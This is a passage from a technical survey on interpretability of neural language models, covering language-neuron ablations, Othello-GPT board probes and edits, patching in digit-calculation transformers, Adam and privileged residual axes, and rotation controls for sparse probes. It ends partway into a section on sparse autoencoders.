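Recent studies usually ablate hundreds or thousands of language neurons together. Many select them with a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, called language activation probability entropy. For each language *l*, the researcher measures how often the neuron has a positive activation, then divides these rates by their total to get shares $r_l$. The score is

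$$-\sum_l r_l\log r_l$$

A low score means the neuron is active mainly in a few languages. A neuron that is active on 30% of German tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages scores 0.75, while one that is equally active in all seven scores the maximum, 1.95.

Steering experiments provide some evidence that these neurons affect the output. According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Tang and colleagues changed the language a model wrote in by setting one language's neurons to zero and another's to an average value. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) applied the same score to 21 languages in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Adding to or multiplying the neurons' activations steered the models better than replacing them. As the researchers switched off more of a language's neurons, the models fell back on other languages.

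But steering a model's language is different from impairing its understanding. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) switched off language neurons in LLaMA2-7B and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. It compared Tang and colleagues' selection with random neurons and with neurons chosen by relevance, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output. The table gives accuracy in each language after switching off that language's neurons.

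| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by activation | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by relevance | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

The neurons chosen by activation mattered less than random ones in all three languages. Choosing by relevance worked much better for English and Vietnamese, but for Chinese it also did worse than random choice. The effects were not confined to one language, since switching off the Vietnamese neurons reduced English accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. One possible explanation for the difference from the steering experiments is that many of the neurons help the model produce words in a language, which it hardly needs to do when choosing between given answers. *Language Arithmetics* found that its neurons were concentrated in the deeper layers, which fits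 this explanation.

Random controls also matter because ablating neurons selected for a language doesn't always harm a model's predictions. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared neurons selected for both ordinary and shuffled text with those selected only for ordinary text, in two Llama models. Ablating the first group did the most damage, especially in Hindi. Ablating the second had weaker effects and slightly improved the models' predictions in English and French.

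The activation-based score can also miss useful neurons because it considers only whether an activation is positive. If a neuron's activation is about 3 on German tokens and 1 on all others, it is always positive and gets the maximum score, although a 1-sparse probe could use it to detect German. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead. For two languages with activation densities *p* and *q*, it computes their overlap:

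$$S=\int\min\big(p(v),\,q(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap *S* limits how accurate a probe on this neuron alone can be. If the two languages are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 1 − *S*/2, which is 95% for an overlap of 0.1.

The paper tested the method on seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B. It ablated each selected neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages. Per neuron, this increased the loss in the target language about five times as much as ablating the neurons selected by Tang and colleagues' score. The difference was largest for English, where the neurons selected by Tang and colleagues' score had no measurable effect, while the new ones increased the loss by 1.47 on Wikipedia text. This means the model's probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about four on average. Some of these English neurons were distinctive only in their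 negative values. Ablating the Chinese-specific neurons did almost nothing, but ablating 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese increased the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

English also seemed to be an exception in *LangFIR* (2026), which removed learned feature directions rather than neurons from the same model. Removing two directions in a layer substantially increased the loss only in the target language, but when the target was English, it had almost no effect. The neuron results suggest that such failures may be due to the selection method rather than a lack of English-specific components in the model.

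*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found very large effects in three other models from switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or code. Relative to switching off the same number of random neurons, this raised the loss on the matching text by an average of 1.82 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.19 in the 3-billion model and 3.37 in the 7-billion model, while the average effect on the other three kinds of text was close to zero.

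This need not contradict the drop with size in Pythia. 2% of the largest model's neurons is more than 9,000, and a single neuron can matter less in a larger model even if the language neurons as a group matter just as much or more. The three models also come from different families, so their size may not explain the trend. The preprint is unfinished in places and gives two different figures, 94% and 72%, for the share of the maximum damage caused by the top 2%, so its results need confirmation.

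Armstrong and colleagues also found that switching off the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. These neurons therefore do more than process code, which was not apparent from the loss on ordinary English text.

The same search across four broad school subjects, all in English, found no neuron with more than 60% of its total activity in one subject, although a linear probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy. Ablating the most selective neurons for a subject often reduced performance in the other subjects too. A dense probe's success therefore doesn't imply that the model has a separate neuron, or even a separate group of neurons, for the property.

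## Computed board positions and digits in small transformers

In board games and arithmetic, researchers can calculate the intermediate quantities, then test whether a small transformer represents them and whether it uses them. This is harder with language models, because nobody knows exactly what they should compute before predicting the next word.

### A board that the model never sees

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next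 move from only the list of squares played so far.

Predicting legal moves reliably requires knowing who owns each disc, and a disc can change colour several times after a player places it. The board is therefore a nonlinear function of the moves. If a linear probe can recover the board from the activations, the model must have already done most of the computation.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The probes were right on fewer than 80% of squares, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Probes with a hidden layer were right on about 98%, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

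### Why "mine" worked and "black" failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT by changing the probes' labels. Because the model predicts both players' moves, they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

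| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer measured | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A small calculation explains the difference. For one occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal:

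| About to move | *m* | *t* | Disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe on these two quantities computes $w_1m+w_2t+b$. This averages to $b$ over the two black cases and also over the two white cases, so it can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. Adding more coordinates that carry $m$ and $t$ doesn't help, because separating black from white requires their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute that product, which is probably what Li and colleagues' probes did.

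The linear probe's score fits this explanation, because a probe that correctly identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the pieces on the others would be right about 76% of the time.

An earlier post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how Nanda noticed the pattern. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. A probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once he reversed its output. Relative labels also suit the game because swapping every disc's colour turns black's legal moves into white's, so the model can use the same neurons for both players.

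Some of the 99% is easy to achieve because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe for relative labels reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. These figures imply that the baseline gets about 82% of squares right and that the probe also recovers most of what the flips change.

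### Editing the board inside the model

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time. They added the probe's direction for the new label to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,w_{s,c}$$

Here $w_{s,c}$ is the probe's weight vector for square *s* and label *c*, and α sets the size of the shift. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

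| Change to the board | No intervention | Editing with a nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model's predictions almost always matched the edited board. The direction a probe reads can differ from the one the network writes, so adding the probe's direction could also have altered other squares. The low error counts suggest that any side effects were small.

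The edit had to cover enough layers to work well. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may otherwise recover the original board from information already in the stream, or undo the change. Nanda's first version, which changed the stream at just one point, after layer 4, worked in individual examples but needed tuning.

The model can also predict moves without using its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, its predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than its board representation. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board representation in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model continued to use it.

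In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even in a one-layer model, but that only deeper models used the board to make predictions.

### Dense probes and shared directions

All these board probes are dense, with 512 weights for each label of each square. There appears to be no published test of how few residual dimensions or MLP neurons are enough to read one square. The results show that a dense probe can be accurate and that the model can use the information the probe reads, but they don't show that a sparse probe would fail.

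The test closest to sparse probing counts directions instead of coordinates. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each board square, with 99.4% accuracy. Each probe's answer depends only on the differences between its three readouts, so it uses only two directions. When they removed those two directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels, although always answering "empty" should do better.

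This result differs sharply from the one for the sentiment unit, whose removal barely affected a new classifier. Othello-GPT seems to have no second linear copy of a square's state at that layer. But each of the two directions may combine all 512 dimensions.

Lack of space doesn't force the directions to be dense. Sixty squares have three possible states and need two directions each, while the four centre squares are never empty and need only one each. Each of these 124 directions could have its own axis in the 512-dimensional stream. In a smaller model for a 6 × 6 board, Wong likewise counted at most 163 known directions in a 256-dimensional stream. Either stream may also carry features that nobody has identified.

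The 192 directions of the full probe, three for each square, also have a shared structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, gave each square *s* a vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers and each label *c* a vector $f_c$ of two. The readout for a square and a label is

$$r_s^{\top}B\,f_c$$

where *B* is a 52 × 2 matrix that the probe computes linearly from the residual stream. The probe thus reduces the 512 numbers in the stream to 104 and reads all 64 squares from those. It was still about 99% accurate. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, obtained 99.2% with this probe and 99.4% with an ordinary one.

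The shared probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 in the ordinary one. Part of the difference comes from dropping the unnecessary third direction for each square, which alone would reduce the ordinary probe to 65,536. To test whether the directions were simply low-rank, Lee and colleagues approximated the ordinary probe's weights with a limited number of directions. An approximation with 80 directions had about as many parameters as the shared probe but was only 85% accurate, and reaching 99% took 120 directions. They didn't retrain the approximations, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the shared structure.

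The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares, far more than when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. They don't claim that the model itself represents the board in this form.

Low rank is also different from sparsity, since each of the probe's 104 numbers can depend on every residual dimension.

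Neurons that depend on the board state can still be selective. Singh and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation with a decision tree that used at most four yes-or-no tests of the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The neuron that Nanda noticed seems to respond to three squares, one empty, one "theirs" and one "mine".

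To test the trees' descriptions, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for a pattern that makes a particular move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete, so other parts of the model must also help predict these moves. A single neuron can therefore depend on just a few board features, even if each is spread over many residual dimensions.

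### Reading the steps of a digit calculation

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a calculation with known steps. They trained three ten-layer transformers to give the digit of a number *N* in base *B* at position *D*, counting from zero on the right:

$$y=\left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor\bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*. The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. On test examples that combined numbers and bases held out from training, the models averaged 99.83% accuracy.

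Darade and Thorat trained dense linear probes for each step of the formula. The table gives the best R² (the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains) and includes a worked example with *N* = 500, *B* = 7 and *D* = 2. The last column shows how well a linear model could predict the quantity from *N*, *B* and *D* alone.

| Quantity | Example | Best R² | Where | R² from the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
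| $B^D$ | 49 | 1.00 | Token for *D*, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | 10.2 | 0.96 | Token for *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | 10 | 0.96 | Token for *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 3 | 0.94 | Answer position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The results suggest that the model works through the formula at the token for *D* and then passes the quotient to the answer. But the quotient was already fairly readable in untrained networks, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Hänni and colleagues' result on MLP layers with random weights suggests why the quotient is readable before training.

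The probes may also have learned some values of $B^D$ by recognising the combination of base and position, since each model's probing data contained only ten bases and the same bases appeared in the training and test folds. A control task that assigns a random value to each combination would measure how much this helped.

### What the answer takes from the token for D

The answer positions can get information from the token for *D* only through attention. Darade and Thorat first blocked this route at different layers and measured accuracy:

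| Layers with the route blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Most of the useful communication happens early. With the route open only at layers 0 and 1, the models still get 91% of answers right. Attention in layer 1 reads the residual stream after layer 0, where the quotient is already partly readable but not yet at its most readable, so this test can't determine what information the answer positions receive.

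They next used patching on pairs of prompts with the same *N* and *B* but different *D*. When the answer positions in one prompt, the source, read the token for *D*, they replaced that token's keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and copies) with those from the other prompt, the donor. Doing this at layer 1 alone changed the answer to the donor's in 68% of cases and left the source's answer in 25%. The share that changed ranged from 43% to 81% across the three models.

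In the decisive test, Darade and Thorat patched the route at every layer, using donors that differed from the source in only one input. The donors below are invented for the example above, whose answer is 3, but the percentages are Darade and Thorat's averages.

| Input that differs | Donor (*N*, *B*, *D*) | Donor's answer | Source's answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 300, 7, 2 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
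| *B* | 500, 8, 2 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 500, 7, 1 | 1 | 0% | 99.84% |

The first donor changes the quotient at this token from 10.2 to 6.1, which would change the answer from 3 to 6 if the answer positions used that quotient. The answer stayed at 3. The second donor changes $B^D$ from 49 to 64, which also had no effect. The answer positions therefore take the requested position from the token for *D*, not the results of the calculation that a probe can read there.

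A quantity may become much easier to read at a location during training and still have no effect on the answer from there. $B^D$ is a particularly clear case, because training closed 98% of the gap between its initial readability and a perfect score.

In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing a dense readout changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. A model can therefore use a feature whose readout combines hundreds of coordinates, and may not use one, such as the quotient, that a probe recovers with an R² of 0.96. Finding a sparse probe for the quotient would not change the result for that feature, because the patching replaced everything the answer positions read from that token.

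### Why the quotient is there at all

Darade and Thorat also looked for the attention routes that the digit models need. A set of about 28% of the possible connections between tokens still gave 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, information about *N*, *B* and *D* reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes, and the models combined it there. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three models' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

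A likely reason for this arrangement is that Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of *N*, *B* and *D* during training. A token can read only from itself and earlier tokens, so the token for *D* could have information about both other inputs in only two of the six possible orders. A model that relied on a quotient at that token would fail on the other four. The answer positions always come last, so they can read all three inputs. A model trained with *D* always third might use the quotient.

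The quotient may appear at the token for *D* because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Darade and Thorat suggest that transformations the model needs at the answer positions could also produce related quantities elsewhere, without the model using them there. They didn't work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the models may still calculate a quotient at those positions.

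## Do single residual dimensions carry features?

A probe limited to a few residual dimensions should work well only if features lie close to the stream's axes. MLP neurons have a nonlinearity that encourages this alignment, but the residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Leaving aside the learned scale factors in normalisation, we can rotate the stream by any rotation *R* and adjust the weights so that the model computes the same function. For example, if $W_{\text{proj}}$ becomes $R\,W_{\text{proj}}$ and $W_{fc}$ becomes $W_{fc}R^{\top}$, the neurons still receive $W_{fc}R^{\top}Rh=W_{fc}h$, where $h$ is the original residual vector.

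A model with every feature on its own axis therefore has the same loss as a copy with every feature spread over all the axes. But training may be more likely to produce one than the other, depending on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

### Adam treats each coordinate separately

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah report that trained transformers favour particular residual dimensions. They rule out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers.

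Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam changes weight *i* by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradients, $v_i$ is a running average of their squares, η is the step size and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step this ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount, however large or small its gradient.

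Suppose two weights have gradients (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent takes a step along (3, 1), while Adam's first step is along (1, 1). Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with two features. The gradients become (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Rotating that step back to the original coordinates gives (1.41, 0), so Adam now changes only the first weight. Gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

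Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, make the same point about a whole network. Rotating its parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the model that gradient descent produces, but it does change the one that Adam produces. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) finds the same difference between the two optimisers in a simpler model, a product of two weight matrices. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters.

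This explains how Adam could single out some axes, but not why features would line up with them. Caples acknowledges the gap in a comment, saying only that Adam's separate statistics for each dimension "somehow" cause the alignment.

### Training with a rotated Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested Adam's role in outlier dimensions by training small GPT-2-style models with different optimisers. Outlier dimensions are the few residual dimensions with far larger values than the rest. The researchers measured how extreme these were with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for Gaussian values and much higher when a few values are extreme.

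They also designed OrthoAdam, an optimiser that multiplies the gradients by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's formula to the result and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's scaling but applies it along random directions instead of the model's own axes. The table gives results for models with about 130 million parameters. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
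|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (a relative of Adam) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The gradient-descent models trained for eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam removed the outliers within the normal training time and with almost no loss of quality. This is strong evidence that Adam's use of the model's own axes contributes to the outliers.

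But it isn't the only cause. All the models in the table had a normalisation step with a single learned scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own learned scale again, the kurtosis rose to between 188 and 381, depending on the type of normalisation. With the ordinary softmax, it rose to 323.

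The experiment also measured only how large the coordinates are, not what they represent. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions represent nothing meaningful, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Testing whether Adam aligns *features* with axes would require fitting sparse probes to models trained with each optimiser.

### Matching axes across models and brains

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda and colleagues tested the axes more directly by comparing them with random rotations of the same activations. They used 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention blocks.

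They ran the same 627 sentences through two models and averaged each model's residual stream over the tokens of each sentence. For every coordinate *j* of the second model, they used training sentences to find the coordinate *i*(*j*) of the first with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on held-out sentences:

$$s=\frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\sigma_j\,\rho\!\left(X_{i(j)},\,Y_j\right)$$

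Here *X* and *Y* are the activations of the two models, $d_Y$ is the number of coordinates in the second, ρ is the correlation, and $\sigma_j$ is 1 or −1 to match the sign found in training.

They then rotated the first model's activations and repeated the matching. A random rotation turns the space by some angle in each of many planes. They multiplied all these angles by a number α between 0 and 1 to move gradually from the original axes to random ones. Rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so any change in the score must come from the change of axes.

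With Pythia 160M as the reference model, the average score fell from 0.27 on the original axes to 0.25 on random ones. The drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. The best-matching pair, two copies of Pythia 160M from different random seeds, scored 0.30, but rotation reduced its score by about the same amount. A correlation of 0.27 means the best-matching coordinate explains only about 7% of the variance in its partner.

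De Varda and colleagues next replaced the second model with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and matched each small region of the brain's language areas to one coordinate of the model. A full rotation reduced the correlation by 17% in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and by 27% in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052), and it fell for every model in both. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable regions, a region's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1 on average.

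The advantage of the original axes in the second brain experiment became marginal when the researchers required positive correlations instead of accepting either sign. They traced the change to the largest GPT-2 model, whose late-layer coordinates all share a strong common signal.

### Matching axes to linguistic features

Labelled features are the most relevant targets for sparse probing. When the label is yes or no, the coordinate most strongly correlated with it is also the standardised coordinate with the largest absolute difference in mean between the two classes, so choosing a coordinate by correlation is effectively a test of 1-sparse probes.

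| Feature | Gain over random axes | Models with a gain | Correlation after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of words on three emotional scales | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

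The last column comes from a rotation that de Varda and colleagues trained to make single axes match the features as well as possible. Arbitrary axes would do no better than random ones, while fully canonical axes would do as well as the trained ones. The original axes do slightly better than random axes and much worse than the trained ones, so the researchers call them *partially canonical*. An axis can pass this test and still respond to many unrelated things, because it only has to track a feature better than a random direction does.

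The best rotation is a demanding standard because, for a single label, it puts one axis along the direction that a dense linear probe would find. The tests involved only 23 labels and the models have at least 768 dimensions, so a single rotation had room to give each label its own axis. One rotation trained on all the features together did about as well as separate rotations. The gap between the original axes and the best rotation is therefore roughly the gap between a 1-sparse probe and a dense one. It shows that one of the original dimensions falls far short, but not whether ten would be enough.

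The closest evidence on several dimensions comes from the weights of dense probes. De Varda and colleagues standardised the coordinates, trained a probe for each feature with a penalty on its squared weights, and measured the kurtosis of those weights. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than after random rotations. Sparse probes should therefore lose less accuracy on the original axes, but they didn't measure the accuracy of probes limited to a fixed number of coordinates.

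The advantage of the original axes over random ones mostly develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the average advantage in matching two seeds of the same model rose from 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after the first fifth of training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam's separate scaling of the MLP output weights could leave a residual dimension with most of its input from a few neurons, so that it responds to the same things as those neurons. The growth during training fits this explanation, but they did not compare optimisers.

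### Unrelated frames in models from different seeds

*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, by Mark Oskin, provides evidence that the arrangement of features in the residual stream is largely due to chance. He trained GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. He aligned two of them by their unembeddings and compared the directions in which they represented intermediate concepts. These directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, versus 91.4 for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within a single model gave only about 20 degrees.

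This can be consistent with the finding that axes match across seeds, because the two tests measure different things. Oskin measured where concepts lie relative to the output directions. Two models could differ considerably on that measure while each still had some concepts close to single axes. The match across seeds was also weak, so most of the arrangement could differ between models.

Oskin also tried to choose the arrangement in advance. He drew a random set of axes *B* and added a penalty during training on the correlations between the stream's coordinates along those axes:

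$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}^2$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the normalised average product of coordinates *i* and *j*. Seven of eight training runs succeeded. In the first six layers of those models, the remaining correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than along other random ones. Scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

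The result confirms that a model can work about equally well with very different axes. But axes with uncorrelated coordinates aren't necessarily meaningful. Any set of activations has such axes, its principal components, and each may still mix many features. Oskin suggests choosing axes that make a model easier to interpret, which would require a training penalty tied to particular features.

### Reading 175 categories from signs

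*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, Amazon Web Services) makes a much stronger claim for single dimensions. It argues that the *sign* of each residual dimension carries meaning, that its size carries confidence, and that features can be read without a learned rotation.

Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through four language models on its own and recorded the signs of its residual dimensions. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, he picked 50 example tokens and compared them with the rest of the vocabulary. If $p^+$ is the share of examples with a positive value in some dimension, and $p^-$ is the share among the other tokens, the dimension's AUC is

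$$\frac{1+\left|p^+-p^-\right|}{2}$$

In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best dimension for each category had an average AUC of 0.80, and the other three models averaged between 0.77 and 0.84. For random sets of 50 tokens, the 99th percentile of the best dimension's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.69, so selecting the best of thousands of dimensions doesn't explain the result.

An AUC of 0.80 is still too low for a usable detector of a rare category. It could mean that a dimension is positive on 80% of animal tokens and 20% of the rest. In Qwen's vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, that is 40 of the 50 animal examples and nearly 50,000 other tokens. Comparing against the whole vocabulary also makes the task easier, because many of its tokens are word fragments or words from other languages. A dimension that responds to common English nouns could score well for many categories.

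Nalagatla combined dimensions by counting how many had the expected sign, which raised the average AUC to 0.981. A trained logistic regression reached 0.9997. The gain of 0.018 from training is therefore relative to a vote among many dimensions, not to a single one. The gain is larger than it looks, because the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 1.9% to 0.03%.

The paper tests untrained models, random example tokens and random or shuffled weights, but never randomly rotated axes, so its results show that training makes the categories readable but not that the original axes are special. Suppose there are 2,560 standardised dimensions and a category shifts a typical one by half a standard deviation. After a random rotation, the best of the 2,560 new axes would still have a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, because there are so many. A threshold halfway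 between the two averages on that axis would give an AUC of about 0.82.

The other evidence in the paper has the same limitation. On the best dimensions, the regression weights almost always had the signs predicted from each dimension alone, which Nalagatla takes as evidence that the probe had learned no rotation. But a direction that combines thousands of dimensions would show the same agreement in many coordinate systems. For instance, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best weights are proportional to the mean differences under any rotation. A small neural network did no better than the regression, but this only suggests that the categories can be read out linearly, which would remain true after any rotation.

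An intervention in the paper is also evidence against single dimensions carrying features. Reversing the signs of all of a category's dimensions near the output lowered the scores of that category's tokens in most cases, while reversing a separate set belonging to another category had little effect. But this only worked when at least 200 to 500 dimensions were reversed, and reversing one or a few did nothing.

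The dimensions for a category also barely overlapped from one layer to another. If the category had fixed dimensions, we would expect more overlap, because the residual stream keeps what earlier blocks add unless later blocks remove it.

### Outlier dimensions and what standardising fixes

Outlier dimensions can distort a sparse probe before it identifies any feature. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues trained with ordinary Adam and softmax, the largest value in the residual stream averaged about 7,000 across layers, and about 57,000 at the first token of a text.

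Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and no connection to the feature, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1.5 higher on positive examples. With 100 examples of each class, the first dimension's two class averages will typically differ by about 14 by chance, so a ranking by raw mean difference will usually put it first. Standardising divides each difference by that dimension's standard deviation, which gives about 0.14 for the first dimension and 1.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

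Standardising works less well when the extreme values occur only at certain tokens. Suppose a dimension equals the feature, 0 or 1, on ordinary tokens but is 1,000 on one token in a hundred. Its standard deviation is then about 100, so after standardising, the feature shifts the dimension by only 0.01. The simplest solution is to drop the extreme tokens first. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because the huge activations at those tokens had inflated their results.

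Standardising also doesn't undo the model's own normalisation, which makes every readout depend on the outliers. If one of 768 dimensions is 100 and the rest have a typical size of 1, doubling that outlier reduces every other readout by almost half. If an outlier really does predict the label for an irrelevant reason, for example because it is larger at punctuation and the positive examples contain more punctuation, standardising can't help and better negative examples are needed.

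### Comparing a probe with its rotated copies

For residual dimensions, the random-rotation control described earlier needs some precautions against outliers:

1. Remove tokens with extreme activations, then standardise each dimension using the training examples.
2. Select *k* dimensions by F-statistic for several values of *k*, fit a probe to each set and measure its score on held-out examples.
3. Multiply all the standardised activations by a random rotation matrix, then repeat the selection and fitting from scratch.
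4. Do this for at least 20 rotations, and compare the original curve of scores against *k* with the rotated ones.

Standardising before rotating is important. If one of 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, a random rotation spreads the outlier over all the new axes, where it typically makes up about 93% of the variance. The rotated probes would do badly because of the outlier, and the original axes would look more meaningful than they are. Even after standardising, the rotated coordinates don't have exactly equal variances, so the F-statistic is a safer choice than the raw mean difference.

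Training a dense probe is a way to check the procedure. Its score should be the same before and after rotation if it is trained with no penalty or with a penalty on the squared weights. If the score differs, something other than the axes has changed.

If the original axes have no advantage, they should beat all 20 rotations at a given *k* only about 5% of the time. The size of the advantage also matters, because it depends on how concentrated the feature is on a few axes. If a feature lies entirely on one of 4,096 axes, a 1-sparse probe can read it before rotation, but afterwards even the ten best axes together hold only about 2.6% of its direction's squared length. If the feature is spread evenly over all the axes, the original dimensions should do no better than the rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues found small differences that were consistent across models, so a test on one feature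 in one model could easily miss a real effect. Testing many features would be more reliable.

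## Sparse probes on learned coordinates

A probe limited to a few coordinates will do badly if the feature is spread over many. Researchers can train a second network to convert the activations to new coordinates, then fit the sparse probe to those.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes new coordinates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, then tries to reconstruct $x$ from it. The entries of $z$ are called latents. In the TopK version used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the two steps are

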